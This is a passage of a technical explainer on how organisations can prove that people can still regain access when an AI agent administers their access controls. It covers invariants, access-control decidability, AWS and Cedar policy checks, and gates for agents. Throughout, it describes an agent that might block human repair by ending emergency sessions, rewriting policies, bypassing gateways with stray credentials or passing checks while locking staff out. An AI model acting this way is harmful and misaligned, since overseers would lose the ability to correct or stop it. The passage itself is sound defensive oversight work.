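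How many people must approve an action depends on what the action does. NIST recommends two-person approval for destroying logs and backups, but tells organisations to consider the risks of requiring it where safety requires an immediate response. Requiring two people to approve every emergency sign-in could recreate Microsoft's approval deadlock if one of them can't be reached. An organisation could balance these risks by requiring two people to approve any destruction, but letting one person restore access, with an immediate alert to the others. This gives a dishonest administrator more opportunity to misuse an emergency account, so whoever receives the alert must be able to revoke that administrator's access.

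## What can be proved about who will be able to get back in

Testing with the agent's credentials shows which actions the system blocks today. The agent may make thousands of changes before the next drill, and nobody can test every order in which it might make them. A proof can cover every order, but it requires a precise description of the system.

Li and Tripunitara, in *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, describe an access control system as a set of states, with rules that determine which administrative actions can change one state into another. A state contains everything the system needs to decide requests at one moment, such as its accounts, roles and policies. A state is reachable if some sequence of permitted actions leads to it from the starting state. At the example firm, the agent's update moves the system from the state containing Monday's sign-in policy to the state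 containing Tuesday's.

### Proving that an invariant always holds

Two facts are enough to prove that an invariant holds in every reachable state:

1. The invariant holds in the starting state.
2. If the invariant holds in a state, it still holds after any single permitted action.

To see why, suppose that some sequence of permitted actions breaks the invariant, and consider the first state where it fails. This cannot be the starting state, because of fact 1. So a permitted action must have led there from a state where the invariant held, which fact 2 rules out. This argument is called induction, and it works for any number of changes.

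Suppose the firm's system refuses to remove an administrator unless there are at least three. The invariant is that at least two administrators remain. The firm starts with three, and a permitted removal always leaves at least two. The proof is complete if no other action reduces the number, but such proofs tend to overlook actions that do. Disabling an account or changing a permanent role to an eligible one can also leave the firm with one fewer working administrator, so the proof has to cover every action the system offers.

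An invariant can also be true without satisfying fact 2. Suppose the agent can remove roles only from accounts that lack a "protected" label, and nobody can remove labels. Both emergency accounts start with the administrator role and the label, so they will always keep the role. But the invariant "both accounts have the role" does not satisfy fact 2, because the agent could remove the role from an account that had no label. Neither emergency account will ever be without its label, but the invariant does not exclude that case. The solution is to prove a stronger invariant, that both accounts have the role and the label. Every permitted action preserves this one, and it implies the original.

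### Two definitions of recoverability

Unlike an invariant, which rules out bad states, recoverability allows them as long as people can get out again. Computer scientists can write this as "AG EF repaired" in branching-time logic, a notation for statements about a system's possible futures. The formula means that from every reachable state (AG), at least one sequence of actions leads to (EF) a repaired state. The organisation has to define "repaired", for example as any state in which an administrator can sign in and edit every policy.

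As written, the formula is too weak because the sequence may include the agent's own actions. During Tuesday's lockout, the agent could still have restored the old policy, so the firm would count as recoverable under the formula even though its whole staff was locked out. The EF part must therefore include only actions that people take.

Even with that restriction, the formula requires only that a route exists, not that people can complete it while the agent is still working. Suppose the emergency account is exempt from the bad policy, but the agent's role lets it end anyone's session, and it does so whenever a policy changes or an unusual sign-in appears.

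```
              agent writes              person signs in with
              a bad policy                emergency account
  WORKING  ------------------>  BLOCKED  ------------------>  REPAIRING
     ^                             ^                           |     |
     |                             |  agent ends the session   |     |
     |                             +---------------------------+     |
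     |                person restores the old policy                 |
     +---------------------------------------------------------------+
```

A person can get from BLOCKED to WORKING in two actions, so the firm is recoverable under the people-only definition. But the agent can keep ending sessions indefinitely, each time before the person who signed in restores the policy.

The stronger definition requires people to have a plan that succeeds whatever the agent does. This makes the question a game between the people and the agent. Because software acts faster than people, a cautious analyst assumes that the agent moves first whenever both could act. In the diagram, the people can win only if the firm takes away the agent's ability to end emergency sessions, which removes the arrow from REPAIRING back to BLOCKED. The condition that the agent cannot alter people's routes takes away this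 ability.

| Definition | Tuesday's lockout | Emergency account works, but the agent can end its sessions | Emergency account works, and the agent cannot affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some sequence of actions by anyone leads to a repair | Met | Met | Met |
| Some sequence of people's actions leads to a repair | Not met | Met | Met |
| People can complete a repair whatever the agent does | Not met | Not met | Met |

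A better definition of "repaired" also requires that the agent is off or can no longer edit the bad policy. Otherwise, the agent can write the policy again a second after somebody removes it, and the firm will have been repaired only briefly.

Analysing a game after every change would be slow, but an organisation can usually avoid it by choosing a suitable invariant. One such invariant is that a person can always sign in by a route the agent cannot affect, shut off the agent, and then edit any policy. Those three steps are enough to recover from any state, so recoverability can be proved by applying the induction above to this invariant.

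### Why no program can analyse every set of rules

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no program can work out, for every possible starting state and set of rules, whether anything could go wrong.

Harrison and his co-authors modelled access control as a table with a row for each principal and a column for each object. Each cell lists the principal's rights over the object. A command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed series of steps, each of which adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a principal or object. They asked whether a given right could ever appear in a cell that did not already contain it, and called this the safety question.

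Their proof builds an access control system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape:

1. A principal stands for each square of the tape, and each principal owns the next, which keeps the squares in order.
2. The symbol on a square is a right that the principal holds over itself.
3. The machine's current internal state is another right, held by the principal whose square the machine is reading.
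4. Each move of the machine is a command that deletes the old rights and enters the new ones. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates another principal.
5. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears only if the machine reaches that state.

Mathematicians already knew that no program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. A program that answered the safety question for every set of rules could also decide this, so no such program can exist.

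Harrison and colleagues studied how people could gain rights they should not have, whereas in a lockout people lose rights they need. Their construction also covers lockouts if we add an administrator who holds a right called "admin", and one command that deletes this right if the right for the final state is present anywhere. The administrator can then lose access only if the machine reaches its final state. Therefore, no program can decide, for every set of rules, whether the administrators will keep their access.

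The undecidability result depends on a model in which commands can combine several steps and the system can create new principals without limit. A real system has finite storage, so in principle a program could examine every state, but this may take far too long. Harrison and colleagues showed that without any creation, the safety question is PSPACE-complete. A program can answer such a question with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time in the worst case, with the time multiplying at each addition to the problem. They also found a method that works if each command has only one step. That limit is too restrictive for most real systems, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the original paper, one in its analysis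 of single-step systems, but the undecidability result stands.

People can still prove things about a particular system, as with the induction about administrators. Harrison and colleagues likewise concluded that people who verify operating systems must work on restricted or individual cases. An organisation that wants a guarantee about its agent should therefore choose rules it knows how to analyse before it gives the agent any permissions.

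### Rules that a program can analyse

Role-based access control is the most important restricted case. People receive permissions through roles such as "cashier" or "backup operator", and administrative rules specify who may assign or remove each role. Li and Tripunitara cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. No one administrator can manage a system that large, so organisations delegate parts of the work and need to know what the delegates could do together.

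In *Toward Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, Jha, Li and colleagues studied rules of the form "members of role A may assign role B to anyone who meets condition C". Such rules can move people between roles but cannot create new roles or new rules. With 20 roles, there are only about a million combinations that one person could hold, so a program can search them, whereas the table in the 1976 model can grow without limit.

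The analyst first chooses which principals to trust, assumes that they will start nothing dangerous, and checks whether everyone else, acting together, could reach a forbidden state. In an example by Jha and colleagues, a bank wants at least two administrators to be involved whenever an employee moves between cashier and loan officer. Nobody may hold both roles, so one administrator has to remove the old role before another can assign the new one, and the analysis confirms that no administrator can do both. A firm that has an AI agent administer its access controls should leave the agent out of the trusted set, to learn what the agent could do if it misbehaved.

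This problem is also PSPACE-complete in general. Jha and colleagues found two restricted versions that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The rules in Oracle's database software fell into one of these versions. *Cree*, by Shahen, Niu and Tripunitara, describes a later tool for analysing role rules that also depend on time.

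Li and Tripunitara defined several questions about role-based systems, and two bear directly on recovery. One is whether a named person will always keep a permission ("availability"), and the other is whether at least one person will always have it ("liveness"). They found efficient methods of answering both for two classes of administrative rules. A firm could use these methods to prove that somebody will always hold the permission to edit the sign-in policy, but not that this person can sign in. Tuesday's administrators kept all their permissions throughout the lockout.

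The restrictions also reduce how much work the agent can save the firm. Jha and colleagues assumed that nobody can use the assignment rules to change who holds the administrative roles, and that only trusted people change the permissions attached to each role. An agent with permission to write any sign-in policy does not fit these assumptions. The firm could instead give the agent a fixed list of actions with blanks to fill in, such as "add network ___ to the trusted locations". The agent could then have made Monday's change but not Tuesday's, which rewrote the whole policy. People would have to handle every ticket that did not fit the list.

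### Counting who could carry out a repair

Most research on access control concerns keeping people out. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Li, Tripunitara and Wang, in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, proposed rules about keeping enough people in. A resiliency policy contains a set of permissions that some critical task requires, and three numbers:

- s is the number of people who may be absent.
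- d is the number of separate teams that must be able to do the task.
- t is the largest number of people allowed in a team.

The system satisfies the policy if, whichever s people are absent, the others can form d teams with no shared members. Each team must have at most t people, who together hold all the required permissions.

Suppose that restoring the example firm's sign-in settings requires three permissions: editing policies, reading backups and reading the log. Alice can edit policies and read the log, Bob can edit policies and read backups, and Chen can read backups and the log. The firm wants one team of at most two people to be able to restore the settings when any one person is away, so s = 1, d = 1 and t = 2. The agent then notices that Chen has not opened any backups for a year, and removes Chen's permission to read them.

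| Absent | Permissions left before the change | Permissions left after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Policies, backups, log | Policies, backups, log |
| Bob | Policies, backups, log | Policies, log |
| Chen | Policies, backups, log | Policies, backups, log |

The firm passes before the change and fails after it. The removal follows the principle of least privilege, and the three can still do the repair when everyone is at work, so nobody would notice a problem until Bob was on holiday.

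When one team of any size is enough, the system satisfies the policy if every permission is held by more than s people. This test also works in the example, where the limit of two people per team has no effect because only two people remain when one is away. Here s is 1, and each permission has two holders at first, so the system satisfies the policy. After the change, only one person can read backups, so it no longer does.

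Counting the people who hold each permission does not show whether they can form several separate teams. Li and colleagues describe a five-person office where at least three people hold each of the three permissions needed to issue a payment, yet the office cannot form three teams that could each issue one. The three people who can endorse payments must go into different teams, each of those teams still lacks a permission, and only two people are left to fill the gaps. A small firm repairing one sign-in policy rarely needs more than one team, but a larger organisation might want one team to restore access while another looks for an attacker.

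### A shared sign-in service defeats the count

The model contains only people and permissions, so it misses failures in the systems people use to sign in. The firm passed the test for one absence before Chen lost the backup permission. But even then, if all three people signed in through the same identity provider, its failure would have locked them all out, with nobody away and every permission still in place. Raising s to 2, to test for two absences, would not help because this one failure locks out three people.

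The analysis can include failures of sign-in components if somebody lists what each person needs to sign in. The program then removes one component at a time, rather than one person, along with everyone who relies on it, and checks whether the remaining people still hold all the permissions. Suppose Alice and Bob sign in through the identity provider, while Chen has restored backup rights and a separate account with a security key. If the provider fails, only Chen can sign in, and Chen cannot edit policies. An emergency account that holds all three permissions and does not need the provider solves this problem. That account must not rely on Chen's key either, or losing the key would make both accounts unusable.

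Including components makes the simple count harder to use, because each holder may rely on several of them. For each permission, the program must now work out whether s failures could disable every holder. This is the "hitting set" problem, and no known method solves every large example quickly. Small numbers of failures are easy to check, though. With 50 components, a program can test all 50 single failures and all 1,225 pairs.

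Listing the components correctly is harder than doing the calculation. A program cannot find a dependency that nobody has entered, such as the storage service behind Cloudflare's three logins. The proof guarantees that people can get back in only if the list includes every component that matters, so staff still need drills to find any that are missing.

### How long the calculations take

A resiliency policy is hard to check in general because, for every possible set of absent people, there must be some suitable arrangement of teams. The difficulty depends on which numbers the organisation fixes in advance.

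| Version of the question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One team of any size | Linear time: doubling the list of permissions roughly doubles the work |
| Nobody absent, but a limit on team size or several separate teams | NP-complete: easy to confirm a given set of teams, but possibly very slow to find one |
| Any values of s, d and t | At least as hard as the NP-complete problems |
| One team of at most t people, with t fixed at three or more and s free to grow | coNP-hard: no known method is fast on every large example |
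| Fixed values of s, d and t | Polynomial time, but the power grows with the values |

Li and colleagues proved the results in the first three rows. Crampton, Gutin and Watrigant proved the other two in *A Multivariate Approach for Checking Resiliency in Access Control* (2016).

These results describe the worst cases, and real organisations seldom come near them. Li and colleagues wrote a program that goes through the possible sets of absent people and looks for teams among the rest using a SAT solver, which determines whether a logical formula can be true. The program skips many sets because an organisation that can manage without one person can also manage without anyone who holds only some of that person's permissions. For 100 people and four absences, this reduced the number of sets to check from 3.9 million to 640. With 100 people, three absences, ten permissions and six teams, the program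 took about 1.7 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer of the time. It became impractical with more than about eight teams. The tests used randomly generated permissions, which may differ from those of a real company. A firm with three administrators could do the calculation by hand.

People may also become unavailable during a repair. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (2017) describes research on tasks with several steps, which separates absences that begin before the task starts from those that begin during it. An agent that disables administrators' accounts one after another would cause the second kind. A program can check whether the task could be finished despite either kind of absence, but the check is harder for absences that begin during the task, because the remaining people must be able to finish from every point at which somebody might drop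 out.

One published limit on how fast these calculations can be done has lost its support. For the case in which nobody is absent, Crampton and colleagues found a method whose running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of d × p, where p is the number of permissions. They also showed that with three teams, every method needs time exponential in p if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a problem about whether a logical formula can be true, requires exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

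Crampton and colleagues' reasoning is still valid, but it no longer rules out a faster method because the hypothesis it relies on is false. Fortnow pointed out that this does not by itself make the consequences people drew from the hypothesis false, so a faster method may or may not exist. The results in the table and the PSPACE-completeness and undecidability results do not rely on the hypothesis.

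The refutation does not make any of these checks faster in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm simply tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm would never beat the method SAT solvers already use.

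### Two safe changes that break a rule together

The induction assumes that actions happen one at a time, each starting from the state the previous one left, but a busy system may check several requests at once. Suppose the firm has three administrators and two are leaving. The agent handles the two tickets in parallel, and the system checks each removal against the rule that at least two administrators must remain.

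| Step | Removal of the first administrator | Removal of the second administrator | Administrators left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check counts three and approves | Waiting | 3 |
| 2 | Approved, not yet applied | The check counts three and approves | 3 |
| 3 | The system applies the removal | Approved, not yet applied | 2 |
| 4 | Finished | The system applies the removal | 1 |

Either removal alone would have been safe. Both checks were correct when the system ran them, but by step 4 the second result was out of date, as in the race between AWS's Enactors. The proof does not cover this case, because the system applied the second removal to a different state from the one it had checked.

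As in AWS's case, the check has to be part of the change. A system can ensure this with a lock that lets it check and apply only one request at a time. It can also give the list of administrators a version number that goes up with every change. The system records which version it checked and applies the change only if the version is still the same. In the example, the system would check both removals against version 7. The first removal would raise the version to 8, so the system would check the second again, count two administrators and refuse.

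The version number has to cover everything the invariant depends on. If each account had its own number, the system would detect no conflict between the two removals, because they affect different accounts. If the invariant is that two administrators can sign in, the number must also cover the sign-in policy. Otherwise, one request could remove an administrator while another blocked the only sign-in method that one of the remaining administrators could use.

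Locks and version numbers can both interfere with a repair. If the agent stops working while it holds the lock, nobody else can change anything, so locks should expire and people should be able to break them. Version numbers avoid this problem, but an agent that makes constant small changes keeps raising the number, so the system may repeatedly refuse a person's repair as out of date. The route to a repair exists, but the agent can keep people from completing it, as in the diagram. The written repair procedure should therefore have people shut off the agent before they correct the policy, and shutting it off must not require the lock or a current version number.

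## Checks that deployed systems run before accepting a change

The induction above works only if every permitted action preserves the invariant. A pre-execution check can ensure this by refusing any change that would break the invariant. AWS and Microsoft already build such checks into their services. The simplest ones protect human administrators reasonably well, but they can fail when an agent sends the request.

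### A lockout check that protects the caller

AWS's Key Management Service holds the encryption keys that protect customers' data. Each key has a policy that lists who may use the key and who may change the policy, so a careless edit could leave nobody able to change it. *PutKeyPolicy*, AWS's manual page for the request that replaces a key policy, describes a check against this. The service rejects a new policy unless that policy would let the caller replace it again later. The caller can skip the check by setting a parameter, which AWS advises only for callers who mean to give up their own access.

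When the caller is a person, they keep the power to correct their own mistakes. But suppose the example firm encrypts its backups with one of these keys and lets its agent manage the key policy. The agent might propose any of three policies.

| Who could change the key policy afterwards | Result of AWS's check | Could people correct a mistake without the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | Accepted | No |
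| The agent and both emergency accounts | Accepted | Yes |
| Only the emergency accounts | Refused | Yes |

The check accepts the most dangerous policy and refuses the one that gives the agent least power.

AWS's check on key policies already blocks some ordinary automation. CloudFormation, AWS's tool for creating infrastructure from a written template, sends its requests under a role. If a template gives control of a new key only to a human administrator's role, the check refuses the policy because CloudFormation's role would lose access. AWS tells users they can name CloudFormation's role as an administrator of the key or turn the check off, but warns that turning it off may produce an unmanageable key if the policy names no valid principal.

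When an agent administers the keys, the check has to cover different principals. The organisation would keep a list of emergency accounts, and only people could edit the list. The service would refuse any key policy that would stop a listed account from replacing that policy. The result should not depend on who sends the request, and the agent should have no way to skip the check. The service would refuse the policy that leaves only the agent in control and accept the other two.

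Microsoft's rule against deleting the last Global Administrator account is closer to this in one respect, because it applies no matter who sends the request. But the example firm still had five accounts with full powers after Tuesday's change, so the rule was not triggered. To catch that mistake, a check has to determine what the new sign-in policy would allow.

### Turning a policy into a formula

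A check that only searches a policy's text for the emergency account's name can approve a policy that gives the account no access. AWS Key Management Service, for example, accepts a policy containing a statement that names no action or no resource, although such a statement has no effect. If the account's name appears only in that statement, the search still finds it. Testing every possible request is impractical because there are far too many combinations of principal, action, resource and circumstances.

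*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, an AWS program that translates an access policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. Zelkova then passes questions about the formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any combination of strings, numbers and similar data makes a logical formula true.

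One of their examples is a storage folder for a university course, cs240. A policy Y lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the exam answers. With p for the principal, a for the action and r for the resource, the translation is:

```
Y0:  a = "getObject"  AND  r matches "cs240/*"
Y1:  a = "getObject"  AND  p = "students"  AND  r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"

Y:   Y0  AND  NOT Y1
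```

Y0 is the permission and Y1 the prohibition, which overrides it.

Suppose the lecturer wants a stricter rule, in which students can read only the exam and teaching assistants can read the exam and the answers. Backes and colleagues give this as policy X:

```
X0:  a = "getObject"  AND  p = "students"  AND  r = "cs240/Exam.pdf"
X1:  a = "getObject"  AND  p = "tas"
     AND  (r = "cs240/Exam.pdf"  OR  r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")

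X:   X0  OR  X1
```

To find out whether Y allows anything that X does not, the solver looks for values of p, a and r that make "Y AND NOT X" true. If there were none, Y would be at least as strict as X. In this case there are many, including:

```
p = "visitor"     a = "getObject"     r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"
```

Y0 is true for this request. Y1 is false because a visitor is not a student, so Y allows the request. X does not, because it names only students and teaching assistants. A request like this is called a counterexample, and it shows the lecturer that strangers can read the answers. The 2018 version of Zelkova reported only that Y was more permissive than X, but Backes and colleagues planned to have it report counterexamples later.

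The translation also catches mistakes that are easy to miss when reading a policy. In another of their examples, a message queue's policy appears to allow messages only from one named source. However, it uses an operator that checks the source only if the request includes one, so anybody can send a message by leaving the source out.

Because policies can contain wildcards, the solver's problem is PSPACE-complete, like several of the questions about roles described earlier, but in practice it is usually easy. In a test on a million randomly selected questions, Zelkova answered 99 per cent within 160 milliseconds. It gives each question to several solvers at once and uses the first answer, because a small change in a formula can make one solver run indefinitely. In 2018 Zelkova ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. It now runs a billion times a day, according to *SymCert*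 (Torlak, 2026).

Zelkova returns "unknown" if its solvers run out of time or it can't translate part of the policy. An organisation that uses such a check on an agent's changes should treat "unknown" as a refusal and pass the change to a person.

### Upper and lower bounds on access

Asking whether Y allows more than X tests an upper bound, a limit that access must not exceed. Most security checks are of this kind. Recoverability also needs a lower bound, meaning a set of requests that the policy must allow. The two tests differ only in which formula the solver negates:

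```
Upper bound U holds if no request satisfies   Y AND NOT U
Lower bound L holds if no request satisfies   L AND NOT Y
```

Suppose the lecturer reads the counterexample and extends the prohibition on reading the answers from students to everyone. The new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, so a check for new access will pass it. But the teaching assistants can no longer read the answers and can't mark the exam. To catch this, the lecturer would need a lower bound:

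```
L:   a = "getObject"  AND  p = "tas"  AND  r = "cs240/Answer.pdf"
```

The new policy refuses this request, so the solver would return it as a counterexample.

A policy that allows nothing satisfies every upper bound on access. An agent told to tighten security could therefore pass upper-bound checks on every change and still lock everybody out.

The example firm's lower bound would require that an emergency account, signed in with its security key, can edit the sign-in policy. The bound should not specify the device, network or time of day, so that the solver can use any values for them. On Tuesday, the solver could have returned a request from an unmanaged laptop as a counterexample. Zelkova translates only AWS's policy language, so the firm would need a similar translator for Microsoft's sign-in policies.

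Upper bounds still matter for recovery because they can limit what the agent may do. One of AWS's example tests fails any policy that would let someone stop or delete the audit log. A firm could run the same test on its agent's role, so that it has upper bounds on the agent's access as well as lower bounds on people's.

### Why lower bounds need every layer of policy

AWS decides a request by combining several kinds of policy. Some are attached to the person or role making the request, others to the resource, and an organisation can set caps on whole accounts. No other policy can override a cap, so checking the cap alone is enough to prove an upper bound on access. To prove a lower bound, such as that the emergency account still has access, the check has to cover every kind of policy, because a prohibition in any of them can block that account.

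Checking each policy separately and then combining the answers does not work. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a role called Ace, in account 111, that tries to read a storage bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy gives access to account 111 without mentioning Ace, and Ace's policy allows the read. AWS allows the request because account 111 can pass its access on to Ace, but the bucket's policy, checked on its own, appears to refuse Ace. A checker that required both policies to allow the request would therefore wrongly predict a refusal. If it required only one, it would wrongly predict that Ace could read a bucket with no policy.

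Barnett and colleagues' program handles this by querying Zelkova about the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with account 111. It answers 99 per cent of requests within 349 milliseconds and receives about two million a week.

Their model agreed with AWS's real authorisation software on all of the roughly 1,500 policy combinations they tested. They also wrote a program that followed AWS's public documentation, and it missed two unusual cases. AWS has since corrected the documentation. A careful developer who built a checker from the earlier documentation could have made the same two mistakes.

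### Which products check which bound

AWS customers can examine their policies with IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists three checks, which test whether an updated policy grants new access, whether a policy grants any access the customer has specified as forbidden, and whether a resource's policy allows public access. All three test upper bounds on access. Block Public Access, another AWS feature that relies on Zelkova, also tests an upper bound. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that this feature classes a policy as public if the policy grants access to anyone outside a small set of trusted accounts, networks or users.

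A customer might be able to use AWS's Access Analyzer to check that a proposed policy grants at least a required set of permissions. According to AWS, its *CheckNoNewAccess* function compares a new policy with an existing one and returns PASS if the new policy grants no new access. If the customer enters the proposed policy as the "existing" one and a list of required permissions as the "new" one, PASS should mean that the proposed policy grants everything required. This follows from the definition of the check, but it is not the purpose AWS describes, so a customer should first try it on policies with known answers. This method would also cover only one policy at a time.

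Amazon also runs lower-bound checks. Its security service GuardDuty uses Zelkova to confirm that a new customer's policy grants the permissions GuardDuty needs. Barnett and colleagues describe an internal Amazon tool that tests changes to the company's account-wide caps before applying them. It confirms that the new caps block access that nobody should have and still allow the permissions the company's applications need. This is the closest published example to what an organisation with an administering agent requires, although it protects applications rather than emergency accounts. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues were still working on versions for customers.

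Developers use Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, to decide who may do what in their own applications. Torlak describes five analyses of Cedar policies, one of which tests whether a set of policies allows everything that another set allows. Developers can use this analysis to check both a lower and an upper bound on access. For the lower bound, a developer tests whether the proposed policies allow everything that a short policy written for the emergency accounts allows. For the upper bound, the developer tests whether a policy describing the limit allows everything the proposed policies allow.

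Cedar's analyses also have stronger guarantees than Zelkova's. Torlak wrote them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that they are sound and complete. As AWS explains, soundness means that if the analysis confirms a property, the property holds in every scenario. Completeness means that if the analysis reports a violation, at least one scenario violates the property. Zelkova is sound but not complete, so it may raise false alarms.

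The models took 158 hours of work and the proofs 505, and the proofs exposed subtle bugs. Once these were done, writing and proving all five analyses took one working day. In a trial on eight example applications, solving a typical question took less than 40 milliseconds, and the analyses found possible mistakes in the policies of three of them. But the analyses work only on policies written in Cedar, so they can't check a Microsoft sign-in policy or an AWS key policy.

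| Check | What it tests | Bound | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's key-policy lockout check | Whether the caller can change the policy again | Lower, for the caller | AWS customers |
| Microsoft's last-administrator rule | Whether a Global Administrator account would remain | Lower, on the number of accounts | Microsoft customers |
| Access Analyzer's custom checks | Whether a policy allows new, forbidden or public access | Upper | AWS customers |
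| GuardDuty's check | Whether GuardDuty would have the permissions it needs | Lower, for GuardDuty | AWS runs it for new GuardDuty customers |
| Amazon's internal tool | Whether new caps allow too much or too little | Both | Amazon |
| Cedar's analyses | Whether one set of policies allows everything another does | Either | Anyone whose policies are in Cedar |

None of these checks tests by default whether a particular person could still repair the system, so an organisation has to write that condition itself. The figures published by Backes, Barnett and their colleagues cover only how fast and how often the checks run, not how many lockouts they have prevented.

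### From an agent's plan to a checked change

A check is useful only if the system then makes exactly the change that passed. For the example firm, a suitable sequence would be:

1. *Plan.* The agent submits the full text of the new sign-in policy. Its own account has no permission to edit the live policy.
2. *Prediction.* A separate program, the gate, reads the current settings, notes their version number and works out what they would be after the change.
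3. *Check.* The gate tests the predicted settings against the upper and lower bounds. If they break a bound, or the result is "unknown", it refuses the plan and returns any counterexample.
4. *Execution.* The gate makes the change from its own copy of the plan, and only if the version number is still the same.
5. *Re-check.* The gate reads the live settings and tests them again. If they fail, it restores the previous version and alerts a person.

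The gate would have refused Tuesday's change at the check, and the agent could have put the exclusions back and tried again.

The fourth step prevents the kind of mistake that destroyed the DataTalks.Club database, where the state file changed between Grigorev's decision and the command. The re-check catches errors in the prediction, but it can run too early. AWS's key service is "eventually consistent", so a change may take a while to reach every part of the system. The gate should therefore repeat the re-check after a delay.

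AWS sells a gate that covers part of this sequence. Its service for running agents, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, has a gateway between an agent and the tools it calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers can attach Cedar policies to the gateway, which then evaluates each request before allowing or denying access to a tool. AWS notes that once a customer has attached policies, the gateway blocks everything they do not permit.

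HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes how the gateway can also rewrite requests, for example to replace the caller's token with narrower credentials. The gateway checks each request after rewriting it, so the tool receives the version that was checked.

A gateway policy of this kind checks the tool call but not the state the system will be in afterward. If the tool passes the exclusion list as a separate field, a Cedar rule could stop the agent from submitting a sign-in policy with an empty list. But the rule would not stop the agent from using another tool to remove the emergency accounts from an excluded group, which would end their exemption without changing the policy. The firm would have to anticipate this and write another rule to prevent it.

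AWS Greenlight, which went into preview on 1 December 2026, may reduce that problem. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers describe their rules in ordinary language and Greenlight converts them into rules it can enforce. Before the rules take effect, a solver checks whether any order in which the agent could call its tools would break a rule, according to *AWS推出Greenlight* (CBINEWS, 2026). *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) adds that it looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. Greenlight might therefore find a lockout caused by two steps that each look harmless.

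Greenlight would catch a change that locks people out only if it had a rule against lockouts. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) describes built-in rules against such things as data sharing and privilege escalation, which set upper limits on access. Greenlight also suggests rules based on a company's written procedures, so it may not suggest one about emergency accounts if the procedures don't mention them.

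Some agents change infrastructure by editing templates instead of calling tools directly. AWS describes a workflow that checks the policies in a CloudFormation template when somebody proposes a change to the shared code. It compares each policy with a reference policy, then looks for particularly dangerous permissions. This finds mistakes before they reach the live account, but the account may have changed by the time somebody deploys the template.

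A check on Terraform should examine the list of everything the program is about to create, change and delete, which is the list Grigorev needed to see. Terraform should then make the changes on that list instead of working out a new one.

### What gets past a check

The lockout check in AWS's key service doesn't cover every rule that controls access to a key. A key can have a second policy, which AWS manages when customers share the key between accounts, and the check ignores it. A key policy can also name the whole account as administrator, which lets anyone in the account change the key policy if other policies give them sufficient permissions. The emergency accounts' access to the key would then depend on those other policies, and an agent that edited those policies could cut the accounts off without changing the key policy.

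AWS's key service requires every principal in a new key policy to exist, but it checks this only when somebody submits the policy. If the agent deletes the administrator's role a week later, the lockout check does not run. The gate therefore has to cover every change that could affect the bound, including account deletions and group edits. AWS Config, which tests customers' settings with Zelkova, runs a new check whenever a policy changes. This helps people notice a problem, but only after the change has taken effect.

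The AgentCore gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it. Greenlight's permission check likewise does not rule out the agent reaching another gateway, according to its documentation as reported by CBINEWS. An agent that finds a stray credential, as the one at PocketOS did, can send its request directly to the service. Some gaps come from people's choices. AWS lets customers test gateway policies in a mode that logs the results without blocking anything, and somebody may forget to switch it off. In AWS's console, the check for new access is optional.

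The best protection is to let only the gate and people's own accounts edit the policy. The agent's direct requests would then fail, whatever route they took. This rule limits what the agent's role can do, so if the policy were in AWS, the firm could test it with Access Analyzer's check for forbidden access. The firm would still have to keep other accounts' credentials away from the agent.

*Errors in the checker.* A bug in Facebook's audit tool let through the command that took down its network. Even Cedar's proofs don't fully rule out such errors, because they assume that the SMT solver is correct and cover only the Lean version of the analyses, while AWS runs a version rewritten in Rust. Developers compare the two versions every day on random inputs, which should expose most differences but can't prove that there are none.

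A correct checker can also enforce the wrong rule. Both AgentCore and Greenlight translate ordinary language into formal rules, and the translation may not match what the customer meant. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, points out that mathematics can prove a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right. Greenlight's analysis also assumes that tools report accurately what they did. If an identity check wrongly reports that it has verified someone, the proof does not cover the result.

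A list used to protect recovery can easily become outdated. Suppose the example firm replaces an emergency account and nobody updates the lower bound. According to Cedar's documentation, its analyses consider only situations in which every account a policy refers to exists. A gate built on these analyses could keep confirming, correctly, that the old account is allowed to edit the sign-in policy, long after somebody had deleted that account.

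## Experiments on model-written policies and on gates for agents

An organisation depends more on its gate to block bad policies the more often its agent proposes them. Researchers have measured how often language models write access policies correctly, but they usually don't distinguish policies that allow too much from those that allow too little. The difference matters for recovery because a policy that allows too little can lock out the administrators.

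### Writing policies from a description

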